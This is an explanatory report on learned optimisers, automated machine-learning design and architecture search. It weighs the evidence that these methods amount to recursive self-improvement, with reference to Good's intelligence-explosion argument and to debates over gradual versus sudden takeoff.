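# Learned Optimisers, Automated Machine-Learning Design and Recursive Self-Improvement: A Gradual Change or a Sudden Threshold?

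## How machine learning is done, and which parts a machine can design

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program acquires a skill by adjusting a large set of numbers to fit examples, so nobody has to write the skill out as instructions. People design most of the rest, including the form of the program, the rule that adjusts the numbers, and the examples. Since at least the 1980s, some researchers have tried to automate this design work. If a system that designs machine learning also gets better at designing, each round of improvement could make the next one easier or larger. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. They disagree about how far it could go and whether it would begin gradually or only after some threshold.

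### Training a small network

A small network that reads handwritten digits can show every part of the process. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, trained one with a single middle layer of 20 units. Its input is a picture of 784 pixels. Each middle unit multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Ten output units, one for each digit, then combine the 20 middle values into ten probabilities. The weights and one offset for each unit make up the network's 15,910 parameters.

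The parameters start out random, so the network's first answers are about as good as chance. Training needs a measure of how wrong the answers are, called the loss. The digit network uses cross-entropy loss, which for one picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct digit. A probability of 0.1, equivalent to a blind guess among ten digits, gives a loss of 2.30, while 0.9 gives 0.11.

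The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if only that parameter increased. Computing all 15,910 slopes takes about as much work as computing the loss itself, which is a large part of why the method still works for networks with billions of parameters.

An optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient into changes to the parameters. The simplest optimiser is gradient descent, which moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

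θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇f(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the parameters at step t, f is the loss, ∇f is its gradient, and α is the learning rate, a small number that someone picks before training. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. If the learning rate is too low, training wastes steps, and if it is too high, the parameters overshoot the values they should settle on. Andrychowicz and colleagues computed each gradient on a random batch of 128 pictures and trained for 100 steps.

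Gradient descent applies one learning rate to all parameters, although their slopes can differ greatly in size. Kingma and Ba (2014) proposed Adam, an optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent slopes and one of the squares of those slopes, and corrects both for starting at zero. The step is the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. If one parameter has a steady slope of 10 and another a steady slope of 0.001, gradient descent moves the first ten thousand times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by roughly the learning rate. When a slope keeps changing sign, the first average shrinks towards zero but the second does not, so Adam takes small steps where the right direction is uncertain. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counted Adam among the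 most commonly used optimisers of its kind.

### What people choose, and what a program could choose instead

Training sets a model's parameters, but the rest depends on somebody's judgement. Kirsch (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Automating AI Research* that the field still relies heavily on people to design learning algorithms, architectures, losses, optimisers and data. In a working project, somebody must also write the code and choose what to study. A program can in principle take over each of these tasks.

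- The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections. Somebody decided on one middle layer, 20 units and a particular squashing function. A program can generate other arrangements, train each of them and keep the best, a method called architecture search.
- The optimiser can be a formula such as Adam, or it can be a learned optimiser, whose rule is itself a trained model.
- Hyperparameters are settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. Programs have searched over these for a long time. Kingma and Ba tried settings over a dense grid, and Andrychowicz and colleagues drew some of theirs at random and kept what worked.
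- The data need not come from people either. As Kirsch notes, another automated system can generate it, or the learning system can do so itself.
- Code is where automation has gone furthest in practice. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites a figure that the AI company Anthropic gave in May 2026: its model Claude had written 80% of the code that the company merged into its software.
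- The research direction covers which question to ask, what evidence would settle it and when to give up. Salvaggio describes a 2026 experiment in which AI agents took on research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they failed to recognise when an approach had gone wrong and they needed to start over.

Some of these items are easier for a program to handle than others, because a program needs a description of the choice that it can vary and a score that ranks the results. The learning rate has both, since it is a single number and the final loss ranks the candidates. A research direction has neither ready-made. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as a bet that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". That bet is safe when the signal is the loss on handwritten digits,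 but much less safe when the signal has to measure how promising a new idea is.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

When a program makes one of these choices, it usually runs one loop of computation inside another. The inner loop trains a model. For the digit network, this loop is the 100 steps that adjust the 15,910 parameters. The outer loop changes how the inner loop trains. In the simplest case, it sets the learning rate to 0.001, runs all 100 steps and records the final loss. It then starts again with 0.01, tries several more values, and keeps the one that gave the lowest final loss.

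The outer loop can also change something more complex than a single number. Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the optimiser's formula with a second, smaller network, which the outer loop trained to turn slopes into parameter changes. Learning then happens quickly within each training run and slowly across many runs.

This arrangement takes a lot of computation, because a single evaluation in the outer loop can require many complete runs of the inner loop. *Learning to Optimize with Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) describes an experiment on an even smaller digit network, with 8 middle units and 100 steps in the inner loop. To score one version of the learned optimiser, the experimenters froze it and used it to train 20 fresh copies of the network. At 100 steps per copy, each score took 2,000 training steps.

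In both experiments, the outer loop used Adam, an ordinary hand-written optimiser, to make its adjustments. Nobody used the new optimiser to find another, so the outer loop produced a better way of training digit networks but did not itself improve. Improvement becomes recursive only when its results improve the process that makes further improvements, and the two-loop arrangement does not guarantee that.

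### Good's argument

The argument for expecting such feedback, and large effects from it, is older than learned optimisers. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1965, and Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to a paper Good wrote in 1959. The argument runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
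2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the first such machine, it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the successor of that one.

Good stated the first three steps and called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The last two are implicit in his text, and the philosopher David Chalmers later spelled them out. Good also wrote that people would not have to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was willing to explain how they could control it. Many quotations omit this condition, but Vernor Vinge includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast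 artificial neural circuitry" and declined to guess at the principles of later ones, since machines would design them. He thought the first would probably arrive within the twentieth century, which it did not, but the argument doesn't depend on the date.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault because they follow largely from the definition. The argument depends mainly on the repetition. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the crucial assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He lists several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10% in one generation leads to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains keep halving, the sequence never ends but the total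 improvement stops at about 21%, so a machine that designs better machines is not enough for an explosion.

Good's argument began with a machine that beats people at everything, whereas architecture search and learned optimisers begin with programs that may beat people at one narrow part of design while people do the rest. Chalmers's version of the argument allows for this narrower start. It requires some capacity, not necessarily general intelligence, whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with that same capacity. He offers programming ability as a candidate. The process could also start well below the human level if a system there could produce a significantly better successor, and so on, although Chalmers found it far from obvious that any such system exists. He also observed that if machine learning does produce human-level AI, people will probably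 soon be able to go further by improving the learning algorithm, which is what an outer loop works on.

How much recursive self-improvement has already happened depends on how broadly the term is defined. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it to the whole range, from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases in which the gains soon fade. Its early examples of AI taking on part of the work include the learned optimiser of 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that takes up much of the computation in neural networks. In that broad sense, recursive self-improvement is arguably under way. Salvaggio is more sceptical and reasonably asks what the "self" refers to. A model that writes code for a company full of researchers is part of a system that improves, but that does not show the model could sustain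 the improvement alone.

### Gradual or sudden, slow or fast

Discussions of what would happen next often conflate whether the change would be gradual or sudden with how long it would take. The change is gradual if capability passes through the intermediate levels, and sudden if a single step is worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats speed and suddenness as separate properties, because a fast change can follow a smooth curve and a slow one can contain surprising breakthroughs.

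"Takeoff" usually means the passage from AI of modest influence to AI of overwhelming influence, but writers disagree about what makes it slow. AI Impacts, a research group, compares two definitions. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. For the AI researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate. Christiano calls this slow because a milder acceleration comes before the extreme one.

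The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* complains that calling a smooth takeoff "slow" misleads people into expecting more time. It argues that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner, because AI contributes to AI research throughout and each advance helps with the next. A sudden takeoff implies that little of this help arrived until near the end. The argument is tentative and concerns averages, but it does show that a gradual takeoff does not guarantee time to adjust.

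The researcher Tom Davidson forecasts change that is both gradual and fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. If progress were even over those three years, the share of jobs AI could do would rise by a little over two percentage points a month, so no single month would look like a jump. The post compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down.

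Whether automated design leads to anything like Good's explosion, and by which of these routes, depends on several questions. How well do learned optimisers work on networks unlike the ones they trained on, and how much of the remaining design work can programs do? What would show that a system has become better at improving itself? When does that kind of feedback speed up, and when does it fade? Is there a point beyond which the process would continue without people, and would systems reach it gradually or in one step? Which measurements could show whether the change is gradual or sudden while it is still happening?

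## Learned optimisers: how they work and how well they do

A learned optimiser does the same job as Adam, but uses an update rule trained by an outer loop. Nearly every machine-learning project needs an optimiser, so a better one would speed up much of the field's later work, including the search for the next optimiser. After ten years of research, learned optimisers take far less compute to produce, but there is much weaker evidence that they beat the best hand-designed optimisers, especially on large models.

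### The two-level problem

Write θ for the parameters of the network in training and φ for the parameters of the optimiser. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, state the problem at two levels. In slightly simplified notation, the inner loop repeats

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − u(gₜ, sₜ; φ)

for N steps, and the outer loop looks for

φ* = arg min over φ of (1/M) Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ(φ))

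In the first line, gₜ is the gradient at step t, sₜ is the information the optimiser stores from earlier steps, and u is the learned rule. In the second, i runs over M tasks, each a complete training problem with its own data, loss and starting network. θᵢ(φ) is the network's parameters on task i after N steps under the rule φ, and Lᵢ is the loss at that point. So φ* is the rule that gives the lowest average final loss across the tasks. If u only multiplies the gradient by a number, and φ contains only that number, finding φ* is an ordinary search for a good learning rate.

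Some researchers minimise the loss averaged over all N steps instead of the loss at the end. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) does this for the learned optimiser of the same name. An optimiser trained only on its final loss can leave the loss high for most of the run and reduce it late, while one trained on the average has to make progress throughout.

### One update, step by step

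Celo2 is a convenient example because its rule is small. Take a weight of 0.50 whose gradient at this step is 2.0.

1. The optimiser refreshes its memory. It keeps three running averages of the weight's gradient, which at each step retain 90%, 99% and 99.9% of their old value. If all three stood at 1.0, they move to 1.1, 1.01 and 1.001. The first reflects roughly the last ten steps and the third roughly the last thousand. Other averages track the squared gradient of this weight and of its whole row and column in the weight matrix.
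2. These numbers, together with the gradient and the weight itself, make up the weight's features. Celo2 divides each feature by its typical size across the matrix, so that the rule sees similar inputs whether the gradients are huge or tiny.
3. The features go into a small network with two hidden layers of eight units, which puts out one number, the proposed change.
4. Celo2 collects the proposals for all the weights in the matrix, evens them out with a step borrowed from the optimiser Muon, and rescales them to a typical size of 1.
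5. It multiplies the result by a learning rate and subtracts it. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a rescaled proposal of 1.5, the weight goes from 0.50 to 0.4997.

The same small network updates every weight, so an optimiser with a few hundred parameters can train a network of any size. An earlier design that Celo2 builds on had 197 parameters and took 39 features for each weight as input. It output a direction d and a magnitude m, and changed the weight by 0.001 · d · exp(0.001m). Moudgil and colleagues found that the rule did better on new tasks without the magnitude.

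### Why meta-training is hard

φ can be trained like any other network, by computing the gradient of the outer loss and stepping against it, but this is often unreliable over long runs. φ affects the final loss through every one of the N updates, so the chain rule gives a product with one factor for each step. Over 200 steps, that product is about 17,000 if every factor is 1.05 and about 1/29,000 if every factor is 0.95. Real factors are matrices that vary from step to step, so the gradient of a long run tends to explode, vanish or become too noisy to use.

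Evolution strategies avoid the product altogether. They estimate the gradient from the outside, by changing φ slightly and watching what happens to the loss:

∇J(φ) ≈ (1/2σ²P) Σᵢ εᵢ [J(φ + εᵢ) − J(φ − εᵢ)]

J is the outer loss, each εᵢ is a random nudge to all of the optimiser's parameters, σ sets the size of the nudges, and P is the number of nudges. If a nudge in one direction leads to a loss of 0.40 and the opposite nudge leads to 0.44, the outer loop moves φ in the first direction. With enough nudges, the moves average out to a useful gradient. The method uses only the loss from each training run, not the steps inside it, so a badly behaved chain of factors doesn't affect it.

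The drawback is the amount of compute required, since every nudge needs its own training run. Persistent evolution strategies, a refinement of the method, splits each run into short segments (50 steps for Celo2) and updates φ after each one without restarting the network. Updating after such short segments would normally favour rules that look good for 50 steps and do damage later. The refinement corrects for this by attributing each loss to the sum of all the nudges since the run began. Even so, Celo2's meta-training took 100,000 such updates on eight tasks at a time, or about 40 million inner steps, which is feasible only because the networks are tiny.

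Tiny tasks and short runs create a further problem. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that an optimiser's errors accumulate, so a run that starts well may diverge after thousands of steps. Meta-training usually starts each run from a fresh random network, so the optimiser is trained most on the early steps, which it learns quickly, and least on the late steps where it fails. Celo2 was meta-trained on runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, while training a useful model can take far more.

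### From 2016 to VeLO

The learned optimiser of Andrychowicz and colleagues was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and it too handled each parameter separately. Later work showed that such networks tend to rediscover techniques people already knew. In 2020, Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed trained optimisers and found momentum, which follows an average of recent gradients, and gradient clipping, which limits the effect of unusually large ones. This is reassuring because the outer loop had found sensible rules that nobody supplied. It also suggests that a formula could provide much of a learned optimiser's advantage over plain gradient descent.

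In 2022 a team led by Luke Metz scaled up the meta-training of a learned optimiser called VeLO. In VeLO, a recurrent network took in information about each layer of the model being trained and generated a small network that updated the layer's weights. The team meta-trained VeLO with evolution strategies on thousands of tasks, including training image classifiers, language models and autoencoders. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running a single TPU, one of Google's AI chips, for more than 300 years. Moudgil and colleagues estimated that this was around ten times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3.

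Metz's team reported that VeLO trained at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on half the tasks in their own test suite, and 16 times as fast on 14% of them. They also said that it had no settings for the user to tune. An optimiser that saves a quarter of the computation in each later run would recover the 4,000 chip-months used to train VeLO once people had applied it to runs that would otherwise have taken 16,000. The field as a whole uses far more than that, so VeLO could conceivably save more computation than its training used, but only if the gains carry over to new tasks in other people's work.

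### The independent test of VeLO

Rezk and colleagues checked this on four workloads from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes standard benchmarks. The workloads were classifying photographs, predicting properties of molecules, predicting clicks on advertisements, and reconstructing medical scans. The hand-designed competitors were Adam, two of its variants, and two forms of gradient descent with momentum, all left at their default settings. The team measured how long each optimiser took to reach a target score and, separately, its loss after a fixed number of steps.

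VeLO does have a setting that needs tuning: the user must specify in advance how many steps the run will last, and VeLO adjusts its updates to that number. On the advertising task, it missed the training target when the team set the full number of steps that fitted into the time limit, but reached it when they set 75% of that number. On the molecule task, the effect was the reverse.

VeLO did not consistently reach a lower loss. After a fixed number of steps, it had the lowest training loss on the molecule task, but on photographs its training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam. On held-out data (examples kept out of training), VeLO was instead the best optimiser on photographs and the worst on molecules.

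VeLO was also no faster at reducing the training loss, although it had been meta-trained to do that. Adam reached all four training targets within the time limit, while VeLO reached one.

VeLO did better on held-out data than these conclusions suggest. With a time limit, it reached three of the four held-out targets, while Adam reached one and the best of the other optimisers reached two. Rezk and colleagues explain this partly by overfitting. On several of these tasks, fully minimising the training loss worsens performance on new data, so a slower optimiser benefits from stopping early. That is plausible, but VeLO might still have suited a user who cares about performance on new data.

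The damage to the argument about cost is more serious. VeLO had done best on its developers' test suite, which resembled its meta-training tasks, and it lost most of its advantage on less similar workloads. A learned optimiser can recover the cost of meta-training only through savings on new tasks, since the meta-training tasks have already been solved. Tuning a setting over several trials for each new problem uses up part of those savings. According to Moudgil and colleagues, VeLO also failed to generalise to tasks beyond 600 million parameters, and most of the money in machine learning goes into models well above that size.

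### Muon and the hand-designed competition

Meanwhile, people kept improving hand-designed optimisers. The usual baseline for language models is now AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, separately from the gradient. The strongest alternative is Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024. Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once, whereas Adam treats each weight separately. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) classes Muon as a "matrix-based" optimiser.

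A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called its singular values. The running average of the gradients for a layer is also a matrix, and often a few of its directions are much stronger than the rest. An update proportional to it would mostly move the layer in those few directions. Muon evens them out by applying the following formula five times, starting from a suitably scaled matrix M:

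M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

Each step changes every singular value s to a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵ and leaves the directions the same. With the common values a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, a singular value of 0.1 becomes about 0.71 after five steps, and one of 0.9 becomes about 0.68. Directions that differed ninefold in strength now count almost equally, so rare but useful directions get a larger share of the update. This procedure, called Newton–Schulz iteration, uses only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do quickly.

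### Cheaper learned optimisers

Meta-training now takes much less compute than it once did. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks, with the images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. They used it to train language models of 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the largest of which was, by their estimate, a million times bigger than anything in meta-training. Celo2 remained stable on all three and outperformed both AdamW and VeLO. On a 50,000-step image task, 25 times longer than its longest run in meta-training, it matched VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On Atari games it roughly equalled AdamW, while VeLO got stuck at much lower scores. The compute needed for meta-training is hardly an objection any more, since even a 5% saving would make up for 4.5 GPU-hours after 90 GPU-hours of use.

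But Celo2 leaves the user to choose the learning rate and the schedule by which it rises and falls during training, whereas VeLO was designed to choose its own step sizes. Moudgil and colleagues searched over seven learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, and the best learning rate fell from 0.000464 for the smallest language model to 0.00002 for the largest. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, show how much this tuning matters. In their independent comparison, they ran Celo2 on twelve small tasks with recommended settings and no tuning for each task, and on average it did 6% worse than Adam at its default settings. VeLO did about 4% better than Adam.

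Celo2 also borrows heavily from hand-designed optimisers. It takes the Newton–Schulz step from Muon and weight decay from AdamW, and it uses AdamW for the embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers) and for offsets. A version without Newton–Schulz and AdamW was stable on the 124-million-parameter model but reached a higher loss. One experiment comes close to isolating what the learned part adds. Moudgil and colleagues set up a variant of Celo2 that differs from Muon only in applying Newton–Schulz to the small network's output instead of the running average of the gradients. The final loss on the 124-million-parameter model was 3.35588 for the learned version and 3.35636 for Muon. When Wen and colleagues tune optimisers for similar models, they disregard any improvement smaller than 0.003, about six times this gap. So on that model the learned rule was about as good as a running average,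 and most of the advantage over AdamW probably came from the parts that people designed.

The 4.5-hour figure also excludes the human search behind the recipe. During meta-training, Celo2's developers multiplied the starting weights by random factors between 0.001 and 1,000 to make four small tasks look like many. Omitting this step from the simpler version raised its loss on a language model from 3.81 to 4.42. The developers chose this and the other design details by testing alternatives on the 30-million-parameter language model, so text influenced the optimiser's design even though meta-training included none.

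Huang and colleagues kept Celo2's architecture but changed its meta-training. Their method, ELO, gives the optimiser more practice on late steps by saving the network at the point where a run reached its lowest loss. In their chosen setting, 80% of new runs start from a saved point. Practising on these harder steps can destabilise meta-training, so the optimiser first imitates a hand-designed optimiser and gradually switches to reducing the loss by itself. Muon was the best one for Celo2 to imitate.

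ELO needs less than seven GPU-hours, and its results are the best yet for a learned optimiser of this kind. With it, Celo2 beat tuned versions of AdamW and Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a vision transformer reached 76.4% accuracy with a learned optimiser and 74.0% with AdamW, although the learned optimisers needed more heavily altered training pictures to do their best. At 1.3 billion parameters, however, Muon again had the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They expect larger-scale meta-training to help, and it may, but VeLO is the only large attempt so far and its results are not encouraging.

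The optimiser that Choi and colleagues published in October 2026 instead stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time: the latest step, the two before it, the four before those, and so on. A network of 37,389 parameters then sets the weight of each stretch in the next update, for up to 256 of the model's parameters at a time. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on networks with fewer than 9,000 parameters. Over the twelve small tasks, the optimiser improved on default Adam by an average of 5.3% with no tuning for any task, compared with 3.7% for the best of the tuned hand-designed optimisers. Tuned AdamW did better on a small vision transformer, with 33.5% accuracy against 31.2%, but finding its settings took 17 runs and 7.5 GPU-hours.

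There is less evidence for larger models. On BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters, the new optimiser and Adam both finished with a loss of 7.41. The much smaller BERT-Tiny had reached 3.46 with the new optimiser, so neither optimiser seems to have trained the larger model well, and the tie is weak evidence of how the new optimiser performs at scale. The main comparisons do not include Muon.

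In all three projects, a person chose the meta-training tasks and the form of the rule. ELO used AdamW to adjust φ, and the gradient-history optimiser used Adam. Other researchers have had learned optimisers train themselves, which comes closer to a recursive loop.

### How much a better optimiser can give

If a learned optimiser overtook Muon on large models, the benefit would depend on how much room there is for improvement. The record of hand-designed optimisers gives some idea of this. Developers have often reported that a new optimiser trains language models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of these comparisons used a poorly tuned AdamW. They found that changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast.

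Their own benchmark covered eleven optimisers and models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models they tuned each optimiser one setting at a time until nothing more improved. To measure a speed-up, they fitted a curve for how AdamW's loss falls as the amount of training text D grows:

L(D) = αD⁻ᴮ + β

The curve shows how much text AdamW would need to match another optimiser's final loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and the other optimiser needed 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

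No optimiser trained models more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, all worked on whole matrices. For models up to 520 million parameters, they were around 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, though their update rules were quite different. Lion, a formula that a program found by search, performed about as well as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's speed-up dropped to about 1.1 times, and training with it gave an average score of 67.0 on ten tests of language ability, against 67.2 with AdamW. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

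Other researchers dispute the downward trend. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes much of the variation between studies to how people adjust the settings as models grow, and finds that the gains hold up with suitable rules for scaling the learning rate and weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, the benchmark's settings came from a formula fitted to smaller models, and the team checked the formula with a full search only for AdamW. If the formula was less accurate for Muon, the benchmark understated Muon's speed-up. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) also reports larger gains, with Muon worth 1.4 to 1.7 times as much training text across most of the training lengths it covers. That result concerns longer training more than larger models, so it does not settle whether the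 advantage shrinks with size.

The disagreement does not make an enormous difference to the cost of training. A speed-up of 1.1 saves 9% of the training text, 1.4 saves 29% and 1.7 saves 41%. The extra work in each step, which a good implementation keeps under 10%, offsets a little of the saving. Training a leading model is so expensive that any of these savings is well worth having. But a developer makes each saving only once, because the next optimiser has to improve on Muon, not on AdamW. Several different matrix-based rules ended up at about the same speed, which hints that improvements of this kind may be running out. Nobody has proved such a limit, and a learned rule might exploit something that people have missed. So far, though, better optimisers have lowered the cost of training by a modest factor, and nothing in these results resembles a self-reinforcing process.

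The developers of leading language models have not publicly adopted learned optimisers. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) lists the optimisers used to train prominent models as of June 2026, including the 28 models that scored highest on a widely used index. Every optimiser that developers had disclosed was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. GPT-3 used Adam, DeepSeek-V3 used AdamW and, according to Wen and colleagues, Kimi K2 used a variant of Muon. Muon went from first publication to use in a leading model within about a year, which suggests that developers will switch when they see a clear gain. Many developers disclose nothing about their optimiser, so one of them could be using a learned optimiser privately.

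## Automated design of networks and learning algorithms

The optimiser is one of many choices in a machine-learning project. Researchers in automated machine learning, or AutoML, try to have programs make the other choices too, and sometimes design the whole learning algorithm. Programs now match or beat experts on many design problems where a computer can score each attempt. They do much worse when success depends on having a new idea and recognising whether it is any good.

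### The three parts of a search

Every automated design method needs a search space, a proposer and an evaluator. The search space is the set of designs the method can express. The proposer picks candidates from that set, and the evaluator scores them to determine which to keep and what to try next. In a search for a learning rate, the proposer may be just a list of values to try. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the loops of self-improving AI agents into generating a candidate, getting feedback on it and deciding what to retain.

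People normally design all three parts, and their knowledge can influence the results through any of them. For instance, if the search space contains only sensible designs, even a crude proposer will appear effective.

Scores are rarely exact, and searching makes the errors matter more. If 100 candidates are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent winner will look about 1.25 points better than it is. This overestimate grows with the size of the search, so careful teams score the finalists again on fresh data.

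### Choosing an architecture

Architecture search leaves the least for the program to decide. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They searched over convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters across the picture. A person usually chooses the size and number of those filters, but here a recurrent network, called the controller, chose them.

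1. For each layer in turn, the controller picks a filter height and width of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. It also picks which earlier layers feed into this one.
2. The system builds the network and trains it on 45,000 pictures, going through them 50 times.
3. It measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other pictures and turns this into a reward, R.
4. It adjusts the controller so that the choices behind better-than-usual networks become more likely.

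The last step follows an estimate of the gradient of the expected reward:

∇J ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇log P(aₜ | earlier choices) · (Rₖ − b)

Here m is the number of networks in a batch, aₜ is the t-th choice the controller made for network k, and b is a running average of past rewards. If b is 0.5 and a network gets a reward of 0.6, every choice in that network becomes a little more likely, including any bad ones. Good choices can be told apart from bad ones only after many networks, so the method needs a lot of computation.

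The filter options alone give 64 possibilities for each layer, or about 10²⁷ designs for a 15-layer network. The search trained 12,800 networks, using 800 GPUs at once. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that this took two weeks, or about 30 years on a single GPU.

The best network had an error rate of 3.65%. The closest comparable hand-designed network had 3.74%, but another version of that network had 3.46%, so the search matched human designs but did not beat them. The plain search produced a network with an error rate of 5.50%. To reach 3.65%, Zoph and Le narrowed the options, placed two pooling layers (which shrink the picture) themselves, and added 40 filters to every layer of the winning design. They also chose the optimiser, the data and the length of training in advance, and tuned the learning rate afterwards. Their second experiment was a clearer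 success. The controller designed a new recurrent unit for predicting text, which reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard collection, 3.6 better than the previous best. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, roughly as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better.

Later methods reduced the compute needed to evaluate each candidate. In weight sharing, all the candidates are parts of one large network and use its weights, so the system does not have to train each one from scratch. Pham and colleagues used this in 2018 to complete a search in less than a day on one GPU. However, evaluating candidates with shared weights may rank them incorrectly. Li and Talwalkar reported in 2019 that random search with weight sharing did about as well as leading search methods, which suggests that much of the earlier success came from the search space that people had designed.

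### Searching for a learning rule

The optimiser Lion came from a search with more freedom. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched over short programs that take a weight, its gradient and some stored averages and return an update. The programs could combine 45 common mathematical functions. Unlike Celo2 or VeLO, the resulting optimiser is a formula that people can read.

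The proposer was an evolutionary algorithm with a population of about 1,000 programs, all initially copies of AdamW. At each step it made a new program by inserting, deleting or altering a statement in the best of a small random group, and discarded the oldest program in the population. The evaluator used each new program to train a small model, which took under 20 minutes on one chip. The whole search used around 3,000 TPU-days, about a fortieth of the chip-time used for VeLO, though the chips may not be of the same generation.

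Many programs that won on the small tasks did badly on bigger ones. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by testing the survivors on larger and larger models. They then simplified the winner by hand, removing statements that had little effect. The result, with its default settings, was:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

θ ← θ − α(sign(c) + λθ)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here g is the gradient, m its running average, α the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2.0 and its running average is 1.0, then c is 1.1 and its sign is +1. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and no weight decay, the weight moves to 0.4999. It would move the same distance if c were 0.001. Lion also needs less memory than Adam because it stores one average per weight instead of two.

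Chen and colleagues reported that Lion reduced the computation needed for one large image model by up to a factor of five, with smaller benefits for language models. Wen and colleagues later found that it had almost no advantage over a well-tuned AdamW on language models. Both results may be right, since the search had picked Lion for its performance on a particular set of tasks, but the fivefold reduction is a poor guide to what other users will get.

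In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated a larger part of the learning process. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. A hand-designed learning rule specifies what the agent should predict, typically its future reward, and how it should change its behaviour in response. In this search, the agent also produced two lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, took a stretch of the agent's experience as input and produced targets for those numbers and for the agent's choice of actions. Training moved the agent's outputs towards these targets, so the meta-network's parameters defined the learning rule.

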